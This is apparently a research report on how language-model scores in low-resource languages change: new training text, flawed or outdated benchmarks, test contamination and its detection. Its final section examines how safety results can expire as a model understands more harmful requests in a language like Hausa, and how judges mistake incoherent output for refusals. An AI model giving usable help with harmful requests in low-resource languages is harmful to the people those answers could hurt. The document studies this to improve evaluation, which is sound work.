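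| Study | Model | Languages | Tokens in the mixture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Gemma 3 4B | Chichewa | 433 million | 40.0 | 51.8 |
| BYOL | Gemma 3 12B | Chichewa | 433 million | 50.7 | 57.3 |
| BYOL | Gemma 3 4B | Māori | 745 million | 36.1 | 47.7 |
| BYOL | Gemma 3 12B | Māori | 745 million | 44.9 | 51.8 |
| AfriqueLLM | Gemma 3 4B | 20 African languages | 25.2 billion | 40.3 | 47.9 |
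| AfriqueLLM | Gemma 3 12B | 20 African languages | 25.2 billion | 54.8 | 58.8 |
| AfriqueLLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 20 African languages | 25.2 billion | 35.3 | 49.4 |
| AfriqueLLM | Qwen 3 8B | 20 African languages | 25.2 billion | 33.5 | 59.1 |
| AfriqueLLM | Qwen 3 14B | 20 African languages | 25.2 billion | 40.3 | 63.6 |

The two studies used different tests, so their scores cannot be compared, but the gains within each study are large. In both Chichewa and Māori, the adapted 4B model scored higher than the unadapted 12B model, which has three times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

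Neither mixture consists only of text in the target languages. BYOL's contains equal parts of Chichewa web text, English text, and English text machine-translated into Chichewa, which makes about 144 million tokens of each. A language model also rewrote all the text to make it clearer. To find out what each ingredient contributed, Zamir and colleagues added them one at a time:

| Text used to train Gemma 3 4B | Average score in Chichewa |
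|---|---|
| No new text | 39.95 |
| Chichewa web text | 48.77 |
| Chichewa web text, rewritten | 49.44 |
| Rewritten Chichewa and English text | 49.60 |
| The same, plus text translated into Chichewa | 51.82 |

Ordinary Chichewa web text accounted for about three quarters of the total gain. The order of the steps may exaggerate its share, since the first Chichewa text added will tend to produce the biggest improvement.

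Machine translation could inflate these gains. Ten of the BYOL tests are machine-translated from English, and the training mixture also contains machine-translated text, so the model may partly have learned to handle the kind of Chichewa that translation software produces. But this cannot explain the whole improvement, because the model also improved on tests that people had translated. The 4B model rose from 50.75 to 55.25 on a professionally translated knowledge test and from 38.2 to 45.4 on reading comprehension. Its score for translating English into Chichewa rose from 23.2 to 48.7 chrF++.

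Yu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model's score in a language depends on training text in that language. They trained Qwen 3.5 4B, a newer Alibaba model, on their 20 African languages and tested it on five others: Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof. The average for these five barely changed, going from 32.3 to 32.0. When the researchers added 30 more languages to the training data, including these five, the average for the five rose to 48.6. The score in the original 20 languages stayed at 58.3.

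The gains varied sharply by task. Adding the 30 languages raised the five-language average from 24.1 to 56.3 for translation and from 32.4 to 61.4 for recognising what a user wants. Mathematics rose from 8.1 to 21.1, probably because the model could now understand the questions. Logical inference rose only from 33.7 to 36.3, on a test where guessing among the three possible answers scores about 33. A model can therefore become much better at translating Wolof and still be nearly useless at some other tasks in the language.

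### Diminishing returns

The results also fit the idea that new text helps most where a model has seen little. Qwen 3, which officially supports few African languages, gained far more than Gemma 3, which started from a higher score at similar sizes. When Yu and colleagues adapted Gemma 3 12B, its average score in Oromo, spoken mainly in Ethiopia, rose from 41.4 to 54.5. Its Swahili average fell from 66.8 to 66.3, even though the training mixture contained almost three times as much Swahili as Oromo.

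Qwen 3 4B scored lower than the newer Qwen 3.5 4B before any adaptation, and it gained more from training on the African mixture. Its average across the 20 languages rose 23.4 points from 31.5, while the newer model's rose 11.1 points from 46.0. Yu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had already included more African languages in the newer model's training, but they could not confirm it.

This evidence has limits. A model with a high score has less room to improve, so its gains would shrink even without the logarithmic effect. The researchers also do not know how much Oromo or Swahili each model had already been trained on. Qwen's large gains may partly reflect its strength in other areas. Yu and colleagues argue that a model's general ability is a better predictor of adaptation than its earlier exposure to African languages. AfriqueLLM's version of Qwen 3 14B scored 63.6, compared with 60.7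 for an unadapted Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters.

### What kind of text helps

Training on more text in a language can lower some scores. When Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on web text alone, its translation score in African languages rose from 52.5 to 65.8, but its knowledge score fell from 48.2 to 46.7 and its mathematics score fell slightly. They suspect that the model lost some of its reasoning ability during long training on web text that covers few subjects. Adding computer code, mathematics and 324 million tokens of machine-translated text raised the mathematics score from 23.8 to 30.9 and returned the knowledge score to its starting level. Much of the gain in mathematics therefore came from text that was not in an African language.

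The text available in low-resource languages often covers a narrow range of subjects. If most of it is religious, a model learns little medical or computing vocabulary. Labelling tools can make this worse. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite earlier research in which one such tool, GlotLID, was biased towards religious text when sorting web pages, so scripture may be over-represented even in datasets drawn from the whole web.

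Machine translation can fill some of these gaps. *Lugha-Llama* (2025), which adapted Llama 3.1 to African languages, produced 200 million tokens of educational text in Swahili this way and reported that it was more useful for training than existing high-quality Swahili collections. The approach works only for languages that translation software already handles reasonably well, which rules out many of those that need text most.

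Poor translations in the training data can lower a model's scores. Yu and colleagues added 456 million tokens of paired sentences in English and African languages, taken from a large public collection and filtered for quality. The pairs slightly improved translation in the smaller Gemma model, but adding them to the final mixture for the 12B model lowered its scores on all four tests used for the comparison.

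### Models built from scratch

Some African teams train their own models instead of adapting existing ones. Researchers at the University of Cape Town trained MzansiLM, a model with 125 million parameters, on a new dataset covering South Africa's 11 official written languages. According to allAfrica, once fine-tuned to generate isiXhosa text, it competes at that task with models more than ten times its size. Its developers say it cannot yet hold a general conversation or follow instructions well because the training data is too limited. The dataset is larger than previous ones for South African languages but still small compared with what exists for English.

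MORENA, from the South African company Vambo AI, is twelve times as large, with 1.5 billion parameters. It covers 12 African languages plus English and French, and its developers trained it on about 315 billion tokens. TechRadar's *Africa's AI moment has arrived* reports that MORENA had the best result of 26 models on African text, at 1.408 bits per byte. The next best was an adapted Llama model with 8 billion parameters, at 1.423.

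The gap between the two is only about 1%. MORENA also has its own tokenizer, and Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that the tokenizer alone can change bits per byte. The reported translation scores are more informative. Given three examples, a version of MORENA fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 45.8 chrF++ when translating from English into five African languages, while general models of similar size typically scored between 9 and 14.

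All these figures come from the developers. *Vambo AI Releases MORENA, a 1.5B Open-Weight Model Trained From Scratch*, a report on the news site iAfrica, notes that the company had published no results to support its claims. The model is open, so outsiders can check them. Even if the scores are accurate, they show what a small model can do with a suitable dataset and design, but not how much each contributed, because neither MORENA nor MzansiLM has an earlier version trained without the new text.

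### Languages with almost no text

The logarithmic rule probably breaks down when there is very little text, even though it implies that the first few pages in a language are the most valuable. Zamir and colleagues classify languages by the number of words in FineWeb2, a cleaned multilingual dataset drawn from Common Crawl. They consider direct training infeasible below 5 million words, because a model trained on so little text produces unintelligible output. Two thirds of the languages in AfirkaLLM's collection have fewer than a million tokens and would fall below this threshold. A tenfold increase from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens may therefore bring no usable improvement.

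For such languages, Zamir and colleagues recommend translating the user's question into English, having a model answer in English, and translating the answer back. They built a translation system for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, and found that accuracy was about 14% higher this way than when the model worked directly in Inuktitut. New translation data can improve such a system without any change to the language model.

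Training a model on one language may do little to improve its score in related languages. Yu and colleagues found small gains of 4.4 and 2.7 points in languages outside the training mixture for two of their Qwen 3 models, but no such gain for Qwen 3.5. One of the languages outside the mixture was Lingala, which belongs to the Bantu family, as do Swahili and Kinyarwanda, which were in the mixture. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a model has improved in Lingala because its developer added Swahili data.

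### Losses in other languages

Training a model on new languages can also worsen its performance in languages it was trained on earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The AfriqueLLM mixture included about a billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic to prevent this, but most of the models' scores still fell. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.1 to 60.6 in English and from 55.0 to 49.8 in French. Qwen 3 8B barely changed in English (78.1 to 78.7) but lost 2.9 points in French.

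Zamir and colleagues avoided most of the loss. Their Chichewa mixture was far smaller, and with English text included, the 4B model's English score stayed almost unchanged (65.17 before, 65.29 after). To turn their base models into usable assistants, they then combined each one with Google's own version of Gemma by adding and subtracting the models' parameters:

merged model = G + α · (I − G) + β · (E − G)

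The developer made the merged model by adding two sets of parameter changes to the original Gemma base model. One set came from Google's instruction training and the other from training and fine-tuning for Chichewa. The developer chose how strongly to apply each set. The merged 4B model averaged 50.9 on Chichewa tests, compared with 36.9 for Google's instruction-following model of the same size.

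### From dataset to deployed model

A dataset's release date is a poor guide to when a commercial model will improve. Two of the three main text sources for AfriqueLLM, the datasets MADLAD-400 and WURA, date from 2023, so much of the text behind its gains had been public for years. The Qwen 3 models improved by more than 20 points because Yu and colleagues chose to train them on this text. The resulting AfriqueLLM models were still not ready for users because the team did not fine-tune them to follow instructions. Yu and colleagues say a shortage of good examples of requests and answers in African languages remains an obstacle.

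New web pages take time to affect a model's scores. Common Crawl collected the additional Setswana pages in late 2025, and AfirkaLLM was only beginning to publish its results in October 2026. A commercial developer with more staff and computers could move faster, but it would still have to filter the text, train a model and test it. GPT-5.2, whose large jump in Tigrinya is described in the previous section, came out in December 2025, so it is very unlikely to have learned from that crawl. OpenAI may have used older text, synthetic text or a better training method, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

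## How can a score change when the model's ability does not?

Training on new Setswana text changes what a model can do. But a model's score can also change while its command of Setswana stays the same, because of faulty test items, different test content, a different set of languages, outdated answers or contamination.

### Faulty items

Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, checked samples from 12 Icelandic test sets on two leaderboards, one run by the company Miðeind and the other by the EuroEval project. Three researchers trained in Icelandic linguistics labelled each sampled item as valid, flawed (for instance in spelling or grammar) or severely flawed (wrong answers or very poor machine translation).

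Tests that people had written, translated or checked were clearly better. The sample from WinoGrande, a reasoning test that people had translated and adapted for Iceland, had no severely flawed items. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, was machine-translated, and none of the three researchers found a valid item among the 250 they read. Fewer than 10% of the items sampled from a machine-translated MMLU were valid, though that sample had only 28 items.

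Both leaderboard projects also have an Icelandic version of ARC-Challenge, a set of American school science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both, but the quality differs greatly. In EuroEval's version, 20% of the sampled items were valid and 37% were severely flawed, compared with 55% and 7% in Miðeind's. One EuroEval question consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. Miðeind's version gives people Icelandic names, which turned Louis Pasteur into Louis Guðmundsson in a question about pasteurisation.

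A simple formula gives an idea of what such faults do to a score. If f is the share of severely flawed items, a the model's accuracy on the other items and g its accuracy on the flawed ones, then

measured accuracy = (1 − f) · a + f · g

Suppose a model gets 90% of the sound items right and can only guess among four options on the severely flawed ones. It would score 66% on a test with EuroEval's share of severe flaws and 85% on one with Miðeind's. A weaker model that gets 50% of the sound items right would score 41% and 48% on the same tests. Correcting the test would raise the strong model's score by almost 20 points and the weak model's by about 7. If a developer releases a better model around the time of the correction, the improvement over the previous model will seem larger than it is.

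The effect is probably smaller, because a model can often work out what a badly translated question means. Ingimundarson and colleagues point this out, and they did not measure how the flaws affect scores or rankings. They also knew which tests were machine-translated, which may have influenced their labels. EuroEval marks its versions of ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag as unofficial and apparently leaves them out of its public rankings, although anyone can run them with its software.

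Human translation does not guarantee a sound test either. The Belebele paper reports using no machine translation for its reading test in 122 language variants. However, one Icelandic item translates the correct answer, the country Turkey, as *kalkúnn*, the word for the bird.

### Corrections to FLORES

Faults in a translation test affect scores differently, because the scoring program compares the model's output with a reference translation that may be wrong. FLORES is the most widely used translation test for low-resource languages. Professionals translated English sentences from Wikipedia's sister sites for news, travel and children's books into about 100 languages at first, and later more than 200. Each translation needed a quality score of at least 90% from reviewers to be accepted.

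Native speakers have since found many errors. *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages*, a 2022 survey, reported misspellings and wrong tone marks in the Yoruba part. In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024), Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues reviewed the public sentences in Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu. FLORES has a development half for tuning systems and a test half for the final score.

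| Language | Corrected, development half (997 sentences) | Corrected, test half (1,012 sentences) | Edits per 100 words in the corrected test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% | 40 |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% | 21 |
| Xitsonga | no figures | 8.2% | 21 |
| isiZulu | 19.1% | 22.3% | 24 |

Some errors changed the meaning. The Hausa version translated the name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood word for word, and the isiZulu version did the same with Whitehall, a street in London. The reviewers suspected that much of the Hausa text was machine-translated, because some of its wrong word choices matched Google Translate's. The large difference between the two Hausa halves is hard to explain and may partly reflect how closely the reviewers read each half.

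Abdulmumin and colleagues compared the old sentences with the new ones but did not rescore any translation system, so they cannot say how much scores changed. For a score that averages over sentences, the change is

change in score = share of sentences corrected × average change on those sentences

If the corrections changed the score on the affected sentences by 10 points, the Northern Sotho test score would change by only 0.6 points, the isiZulu score by 2.2, and the score on the Hausa development half by 6.3. Scores could rise or fall. For example, a system whose output resembles Google Translate's might match the old Hausa references better than the corrected ones, which would lower its score.

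These corrections covered only four languages. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, asked one native speaker of each of four other languages to check the first 50 sentences of a later version, FLORES+. The speakers judged 34 sentences correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi (Ghana), 12 in South Azerbaijani (mainly Iran) and 1 in Jinghpaw (northern Myanmar). Thirteen of the Jinghpaw sentences had errors that made them unfit for use. For example, an English sentence about police moving protesters back onto the pavement became an instruction to move aside and tidy the houses blocking the road.

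The original makers never published the exact formula for their quality score, so Taguchi and colleagues devised their own. On their main measure, all four languages scored below 90%, from 76% for Japanese to 40% for Jinghpaw. On a second measure, which divides the errors by the number of words, Asante Twi passed with 94%.

The South Azerbaijani result shows how much a writing convention can affect a score. The speaker found spelling errors in 29 of the 50 sentences, many of them caused by a missing invisible character that separates letters within a word. Correcting the sentences took 64 word edits per 100 words but changed only 16% of the characters. A model that spelled correctly would therefore lose far more points on a score that counts whole words than on a character-based score such as chrF++. *Recovered in Translation* (2026), which tested translation into Ukrainian, also concluded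 that the references in common translation tests are not an absolute standard.

### Translated and local content

A test with no errors can still give a misleading score if its content suits some models better than others. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Only 35% of the datasets are translated from English, but translated datasets tend to cover more languages, so when each language in each dataset is counted separately, 56% of the material is translated, 36% is original and 8% is partly adapted. For languages in the lowest of Joshi and colleagues' six classes, only about 20% is original.

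Translated questions keep the subject matter of the country they came from. The Icelandic ARC includes a question on why Nevada gets little rain. FLORES contains sentences about sport, and the Jinghpaw speaker knew of no accepted Jinghpaw terms for a tennis "net point" or a "pit stop" in motor racing. Jinghpaw also has no native word for the season spring, because Kachin State does not have four seasons. A model has to invent translations for these terms that match the ones the FLORES translator invented.

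Differences in content can change which model comes out ahead. Suppose model A gets 80% of general questions right and 40% of questions about local history and law, while model B gets 70% and 60%. The ranking then depends on the mix:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% general, 10% local questions | 76% | 69% |
| 50% general, 50% local questions | 60% | 65% |

A may therefore lose its lead when an evaluator replaces a translated exam with a locally written one, even though neither model has changed. A developer's old model can lose its lead over a new one in the same way if the new one learned mainly from local text.

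In the nearest measured case, Taguchi and colleagues report that Jinghpaw translation models trained on natural, high-quality text did poorly on FLORES+ but made significant gains on a separate test the team had built. An evaluator with only FLORES+ would have concluded that the training text was of little use. The difference in subject matter may explain only part of this result, since nearly all the Jinghpaw reference translations in FLORES+ that a speaker of the language checked contained errors.

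It is unclear how often model rankings change between translated and locally written exams. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted translated and original datasets but did not compare how models rank on them. Locally written exams also make it harder to compare languages, because a higher score in Hindi than in Tamil may only mean that the Hindi exam was easier. Translated exams at least start with the same questions in every language.

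### Averages over different languages

Developers often summarise multilingual ability as an average over languages, and the average changes when the list of languages does. If a model averages 0.80 in ten languages and the evaluator adds five languages in which it averages 0.40, the new average is

(10 × 0.80 + 5 × 0.40) / 15 = 0.67

The model is the same, but its average score has fallen by 0.13. The average can even fall while the model improves. If the next version averages 0.85 in the original ten languages and still 0.40 in the other five, its average over all fifteen is 0.70. A reader who compares this with the 0.80 published for the old version will see a decline.

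When Yu and colleagues added more languages to the training data of their adapted Qwen model, its average score in the original 20 African languages stayed at 58.3, while its average in five others rose from 32.0 to 48.6. The average over all 25 is 56.4. A developer who published the 20-language average first and the 25-language average later would seem to have made the model slightly worse, even though its average in the five added languages had risen by more than 16 points.

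Changing the mix of tasks has the same effect. In those five languages, the Qwen model averaged 58.9 on translation and recognising what a user wants. Including its much lower scores for mathematics and logical inference brings the average down to 43.8. A new test can make an especially big difference to the average for a low-resource language because so few tests exist in it. According to Uppadhyay and colleagues, evaluators typically test each of the 160 languages with the fewest resources on only one to three kinds of task, compared with a median of 14 for the best-resourced languages. An evaluator can avoid both problems by publishing every score separately and comparing averages only over the languages and tasks that the two evaluations share.

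### Answers that are no longer true

Some tests go out of date because the facts they ask about change. The SelfAware test, released in 2023, gives China as the most populous country, but the correct answer is now India. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for outdated answers in five English tests of factual knowledge. They picked out the questions whose answers can change over time, searched Wikipedia and the wider web for the current answers, and compared these with the answer keys.

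| Test | Released | Time-sensitive answers outdated by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% |

These percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions in each test. A test's age is a poor guide to its share of outdated answers, since BoolQ and Natural Questions came out in the same year but have the highest and lowest shares.

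When a test's answer key is outdated, a model loses marks for giving the current answer. This happened to GPT-4o mini on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the test, and to the older Llama 2 7B on 9% to 15%. If time-sensitive questions made up 15% of a test, a model that lost 20% of them in this way would score 3 percentage points too low. A newer model may therefore score lower than its predecessor because its knowledge is more recent.

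The error can also favour a model. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and many of these passages are out of date too. Without the passages, Qwen2.5 7B agreed with the current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the answer key, but with them it agreed with the outdated key 12.2 points more often. The model was reading outdated text correctly, so crediting its answers is fair if the test is meant to measure reading but misleading if it is meant to measure knowledge.

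Jiang and colleagues probably overstate the problem somewhat. People who checked 105 of the retrieved answers judged about 90% to be accurate, so some answers that count as outdated may still be right. The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to extract the current answers from web pages and Qwen2.5 14B to decide when to stop searching, and these two models lost the most marks to outdated keys overall. If GPT-4o mini made the same mistake in the search as in the test, its wrong answer would count as current.

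None of the five tests is in a low-resource language. But an old English test translated into Yoruba keeps its original answer key, so a newly released Yoruba test can contain answers from 2017.

### Leaked test items

Contamination is a particular risk in low-resource languages because so few datasets exist. A developer who collects every available text in Xitsonga will probably also collect the public test sentences. If the only test in a language has leaked, evaluators have no other test to check its scores against. Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 36% of the languages they studied appear in only one dataset, although the count they give, 48 of 219, is 22%.

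In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) measured how much a translation score can rise when test items leak into a model's training data. They took test items from the 2023 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition, and dropped any they found in a body of public training text. They then trained two clean models on that text, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. To give each contaminated model a clean counterpart, they restarted from earlier stages of this training and continued with the remaining test items mixed in. They varied when the items appeared, how often (1, 10 or 100 copies), and whether the model saw the original sentence, the translation or both.

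Training the larger model on test sentences together with their translations raised its score by up to 30 points on BLEU, an older translation score from 0 to 100 that counts the words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. The smaller model gained at most about 9 points. Training on only the originals or only the translations had little consistent effect. Leaks raised the final score most when they were spread evenly through training, which is also the most realistic case because developers usually shuffle their training text.

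Sentence pairs from a test are also good training material, so some of the gain might have been a real improvement in translation. To check, Kocyigit and colleagues tested the same models on sentences from WMT 2024, which none of them had seen. The contaminated models' average gains were up to 26 points larger on the 2023 sentences than on the 2024 ones, so most of the largest gains came from memorised answers.

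The researchers' initial search had found many test items in the public training text: 681 of about 10,200 from WMT 2023 (7%) and 900 of about 3,000 from FLORES (30%). The FLORES items covered Wolof, Yoruba and Acehnese, an Indonesian language. The search counted an item if either the original or the translation matched, and 900 is exactly 300 for each language, so it most likely found the same 300 English originals three times. The 30% is therefore less alarming than it looks, because leaks of the originals alone had little effect.

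Contamination had no measurable effect in languages that were absent from the rest of the training text. Among languages with enough text, leaked test data raised scores more where the uncontaminated model translated badly. This suggests that the risk of inflated scores is greatest for languages that have just begun to receive new data. A leak that had no effect on a model with no other Wolof text could inflate the score of a successor trained on new Wolof text, and the developer might credit the whole gain to the new text.

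### Leaks between languages

Translating a test does not remove the risk of contamination. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), Abbas, Shammaa and Awad trained four small open models on English data mixed with Arabic translations of MMLU test questions, then tested them on the English originals.

| Model | English MMLU, no Arabic test questions | English MMLU, all Arabic test questions |
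|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |

All four models improved, but some of the gain may be unrelated to leaked answers. The contaminated models had more training overall, and the researchers did not train a comparison model on the same number of Arabic questions from outside the test. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may simply have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. On XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the relevant passage, the results were mixed, and Mistral's score fell sharply.

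For low-resource languages, the greater danger is a leak in the other direction. English tests are widely available online, and a model that memorised them in training could score higher on their Yoruba or Lao translations. Abbas and colleagues did not test this, but they cite research in which models recalled memorised English text when prompted in other languages, including low-resource ones.

They also tried two methods of detecting contamination, both designed for English. One shuffles the answer options, hides a wrong one and checks whether the model gives an option's original position, which would suggest that it had memorised the question. Only Llama clearly did so at the higher levels of exposure. The other, Min-K%++, looks for text to which the model gives unusually high probabilities. On MMLU, it did worse than chance at distinguishing leaked questions from unleaked ones.

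The researchers' own method compares a model's answers to the same question in English, Arabic and French. After training on the Arabic questions, Gemma gave the same answer in all three languages 85% of the time, up from 27%. But a model that knows the subject will also give consistent answers, so consistency doesn't prove that a model trained on the questions. The method also barely detected the training in Mistral, whose accuracy rose the most but whose consistency rose only from 24% to 31%.

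### What contamination detectors miss

Uppadhyay and colleagues applied two other detection methods to seven open models released between 2024 and 2026. In the first, STAMP, another language model writes nine paraphrases of each test item. If the tested model does significantly better on the originals, it has probably seen them. The second is a quiz in which the model must pick the original item out of a set that also contains four slightly altered copies, so guessing is right 20% of the time.

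| Test | What it measures | Model-language pairs flagged by STAMP | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | Recognising paraphrases | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM | School mathematics | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM | School mathematics, African languages | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| IndicParam | Knowledge, Indian languages | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| MMMLU | Knowledge, translated MMLU | 2.0% | 19.6% |
| Global MMLU | Knowledge, translated MMLU | 1.7% | 17.5% |
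| FLORES | Translation | 1.2% | not run |
| INCLUDE | Knowledge, regional questions | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| MILU | Knowledge, Indian languages | 0.0% | 21.7% |

STAMP flags a model when chance would produce such a large gap less than 5% of the time. It should therefore flag up to about 5% of clean cases by mistake, so the six lowest rates in the table are not evidence of contamination. The rates for PAWS-X and MGSM are far too high for false alarms to explain, and the quiz scores for these two tests are also well above chance. The methods disagree on AfriMGSM.

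The results for FLORES differ even more. Earlier studies, using different methods, had found signs of contamination in all seven models they checked, while STAMP flagged 1.2% of cases. Both results could be right if the models had seen the sentences but had not memorised them well enough to score higher.

The detectors are weakest in low-resource languages, because they rely on a language model to write the altered text. In Amharic, the altered copies in the AfriMGSM quiz differed from the originals by only 5.8%, compared with 48.1% for Global MMLU in English. A model cannot reliably choose between nearly identical sentences, even if it has seen the original. The average quiz score on AfriMGSM was 45.7% in English and 15.3% in the other languages. This gap may mean that the English questions leaked more widely, or only that the quiz does not work in the other languages. STAMP can also wrongly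 flag a clean model. If its Amharic paraphrases are clumsy, the model will do worse on them and may seem to have memorised the originals.

The quiz prompt also names the dataset, and this alone can change the result. When Uppadhyay and colleagues presented the same 100 English questions once as AfriMGSM and once as MGSM, Gemma 3 12B's recognition rate differed by 23 percentage points.

Even the overall contamination rates depend on which languages they cover. Aya Expanse 32B has the highest STAMP rate of the seven models, at 7.8%, compared with 5.0% for Aya Expanse 8B. But the 32B rate covers only 28 FLORES languages, while the 8B rate covers 204, and almost none of the FLORES languages were flagged. Without FLORES, the 8B model has the higher rate, at 10.3% compared with 8.6%.

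Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. The developers of only three reported any check for contamination, and none of the three looked for leaks through translation.

### How to attribute a change

When both the model and the version of the test are new, an evaluator can separate their effects by also running the old model on the new test and the new model on the old test. All four runs should use the same languages, settings and scoring tool, because changing the judge model, for example, can also change the scores. The table shows invented accuracy scores for a Lao test whose maintainers have corrected faulty items.

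| | Old test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 52% | 58% |
| New model | 57% | 66% |

The published score would rise 14 points, from 52% to 66%. Correcting the test alone raises the old model's score by 6 points, so those 6 points don't reflect progress in Lao. The other 8 points are the difference between the two models on the corrected test.

On the old test, however, the new model leads by only 5 points. Faulty items may have hidden part of its advantage, as in the Icelandic example, where the stronger model gained more from a correction. Or items from the corrected test may have leaked into the new model's training data. The four scores are consistent with both explanations.

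To do so, the evaluator needs new items that neither model can have seen, written to the same standard as the corrected test. Suppose the old model scores 55% on them and the new model 59%. The new items may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the evaluator should compare the gains rather than the scores. If faulty items had been hiding the new model's ability, its lead on the new items should also be about 8 points. A lead of only 4 points suggests that leaked items account for the other 4. The 14-point rise then breaks down as follows:

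| Cause | Points |
|---|---|
| Corrected items | 6 |
| Better command of Lao | 4 |
| Probable contamination | 4 |
| Total | 14 |

Kocyigit and colleagues made the same comparison with the 2023 and 2024 competition sentences. They knew which models were contaminated, but an evaluator has to infer it. A difference in subject matter between the two sets of items could also produce the same pattern as contamination. In a safety evaluation, the evaluator can fill in the same table with harmful response rates.

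Detecting small differences also takes many test items. At around 60% accuracy, distinguishing a gain of 8 points from a gain of 4 with 95% confidence takes roughly 2,300 items in each set, assuming the four scores (two models on two sets) are independent. Comparing the models question by question reduces this number, but few low-resource languages have even 1,000 unseen items.

The method also requires access to the old model, which a developer may have withdrawn. For some translation tests, its saved outputs are enough. If the maintainers corrected only the Hausa sentences, an evaluator can rescore the old model's English-to-Hausa translations without running it again. This does not work for Hausa-to-English translation, because the corrected sentences are the model's input.

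## Why can a safety result expire when a model learns a language better?

A model that barely understands Hausa cannot give much useful help with a harmful request in Hausa, so an evaluator may find few dangerous answers and report that the model is safe. If the next version learns more Hausa from new text, it will understand more of those requests and answer them better. Unless it also refuses more of them, it will do more harm, so the old result can expire even though nobody has weakened the model's safeguards.

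### Three conditions for a harmful answer

To help someone with a harmful request, a model has to understand the request, answer it instead of refusing, and give an answer good enough to be of use. Let u be the probability that the model understands the request, c the probability that it answers a request it has understood, and q the probability that such an answer is good enough to use. Then

harm = u × c × q

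The table shows an invented model before its developer adds new text in a language, and two possible outcomes afterwards.

| | Before | After, refusal lags behind | After, refusal keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the request (u) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Answers if it understands (c) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Answer is good enough to use (q) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Harm (u × c × q) | 0.06 | 0.216 | 0.036 |

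In the middle column, the model refuses 70% of the harmful requests it understands, up from 60%. Harm still more than triples, from 60 useful answers per 1,000 harmful requests to 216. To hold harm at 0.06, c would have to fall to

c = 0.06 / (0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.08

The model would then refuse about 92% of the harmful requests it understands. In the last column it refuses 95%, and harm falls below its original level. This could happen if the model learned to refuse harmful requests in English and starts refusing them in the new language once it understands that language.

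The refusal rate alone would mislead an evaluator. As a share of all requests, refusals rise from 30% (0.5 × 0.6) to 63% (0.9 × 0.7) in the middle column, which looks like a large improvement. The harmful response rate also depends on what the judge model counts. It would rise from 20% to 27% if the judge marked every attempt to help as harmful, since this measure leaves out q, and from 6% to 21.6% if the judge counted only responses with usable content.

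### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats a misunderstood request as harmless, but a model may recognise a few words and produce something dangerous anyway. It also treats usefulness as yes or no and counts all harms equally.

The most important assumption is that c does not depend on the kind of request. Suppose half of the test requests are everyday ones, such as requests for insults, and half are technical. Before the new data, the model understands 90% of the everyday requests and 10% of the technical ones. Of the requests it understands, it answers 44% of the everyday ones but only 5% of the technical ones, because its safety training concentrated on technical requests. Nine tenths of the requests it understands are everyday ones, so the measured c is about 0.40. Once the model understands 90% of both kinds, the measured c drops to about 0.25, although the model treats each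 kind as before. If the model were more willing to answer technical requests than everyday ones, c would rise instead. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that an old value of c holds for a model that understands new kinds of request.

### Models that seem safe because they do not understand

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 500 harmful requests in Hausa. Google's Gemini, used as the judge, labelled every answer safe, which the paper reports as a refusal rate of 100%. Gemini also rated the quality of the Hausa, and put 96.2% of the answers in the lowest of three classes and 0.4% in the highest. On 200 harmless requests, Qwen scored 0.256 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers read the answers to the harmful requests and found that Qwen often failed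 to engage with the Hausa text at all.

The judge could choose only between "safe" and "unsafe", so an incoherent answer counted as a refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* used a judge that looked specifically for refusals, and found that the same Qwen model refused 85.6% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 28.8% in six low-resource ones. Hausa was not among the six and the requests were different, but 28.8% is so far below Hausa's 100% that many of the Hausa "refusals" were probably not refusals.

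Lemofouet and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on Hausa safety examples in four ways, and all four versions again scored 100% on refusing harmful requests. But one version wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless requests, and two others wrongly refused 11%. The score on harmful requests could not show these differences because it was already at its maximum before fine-tuning.

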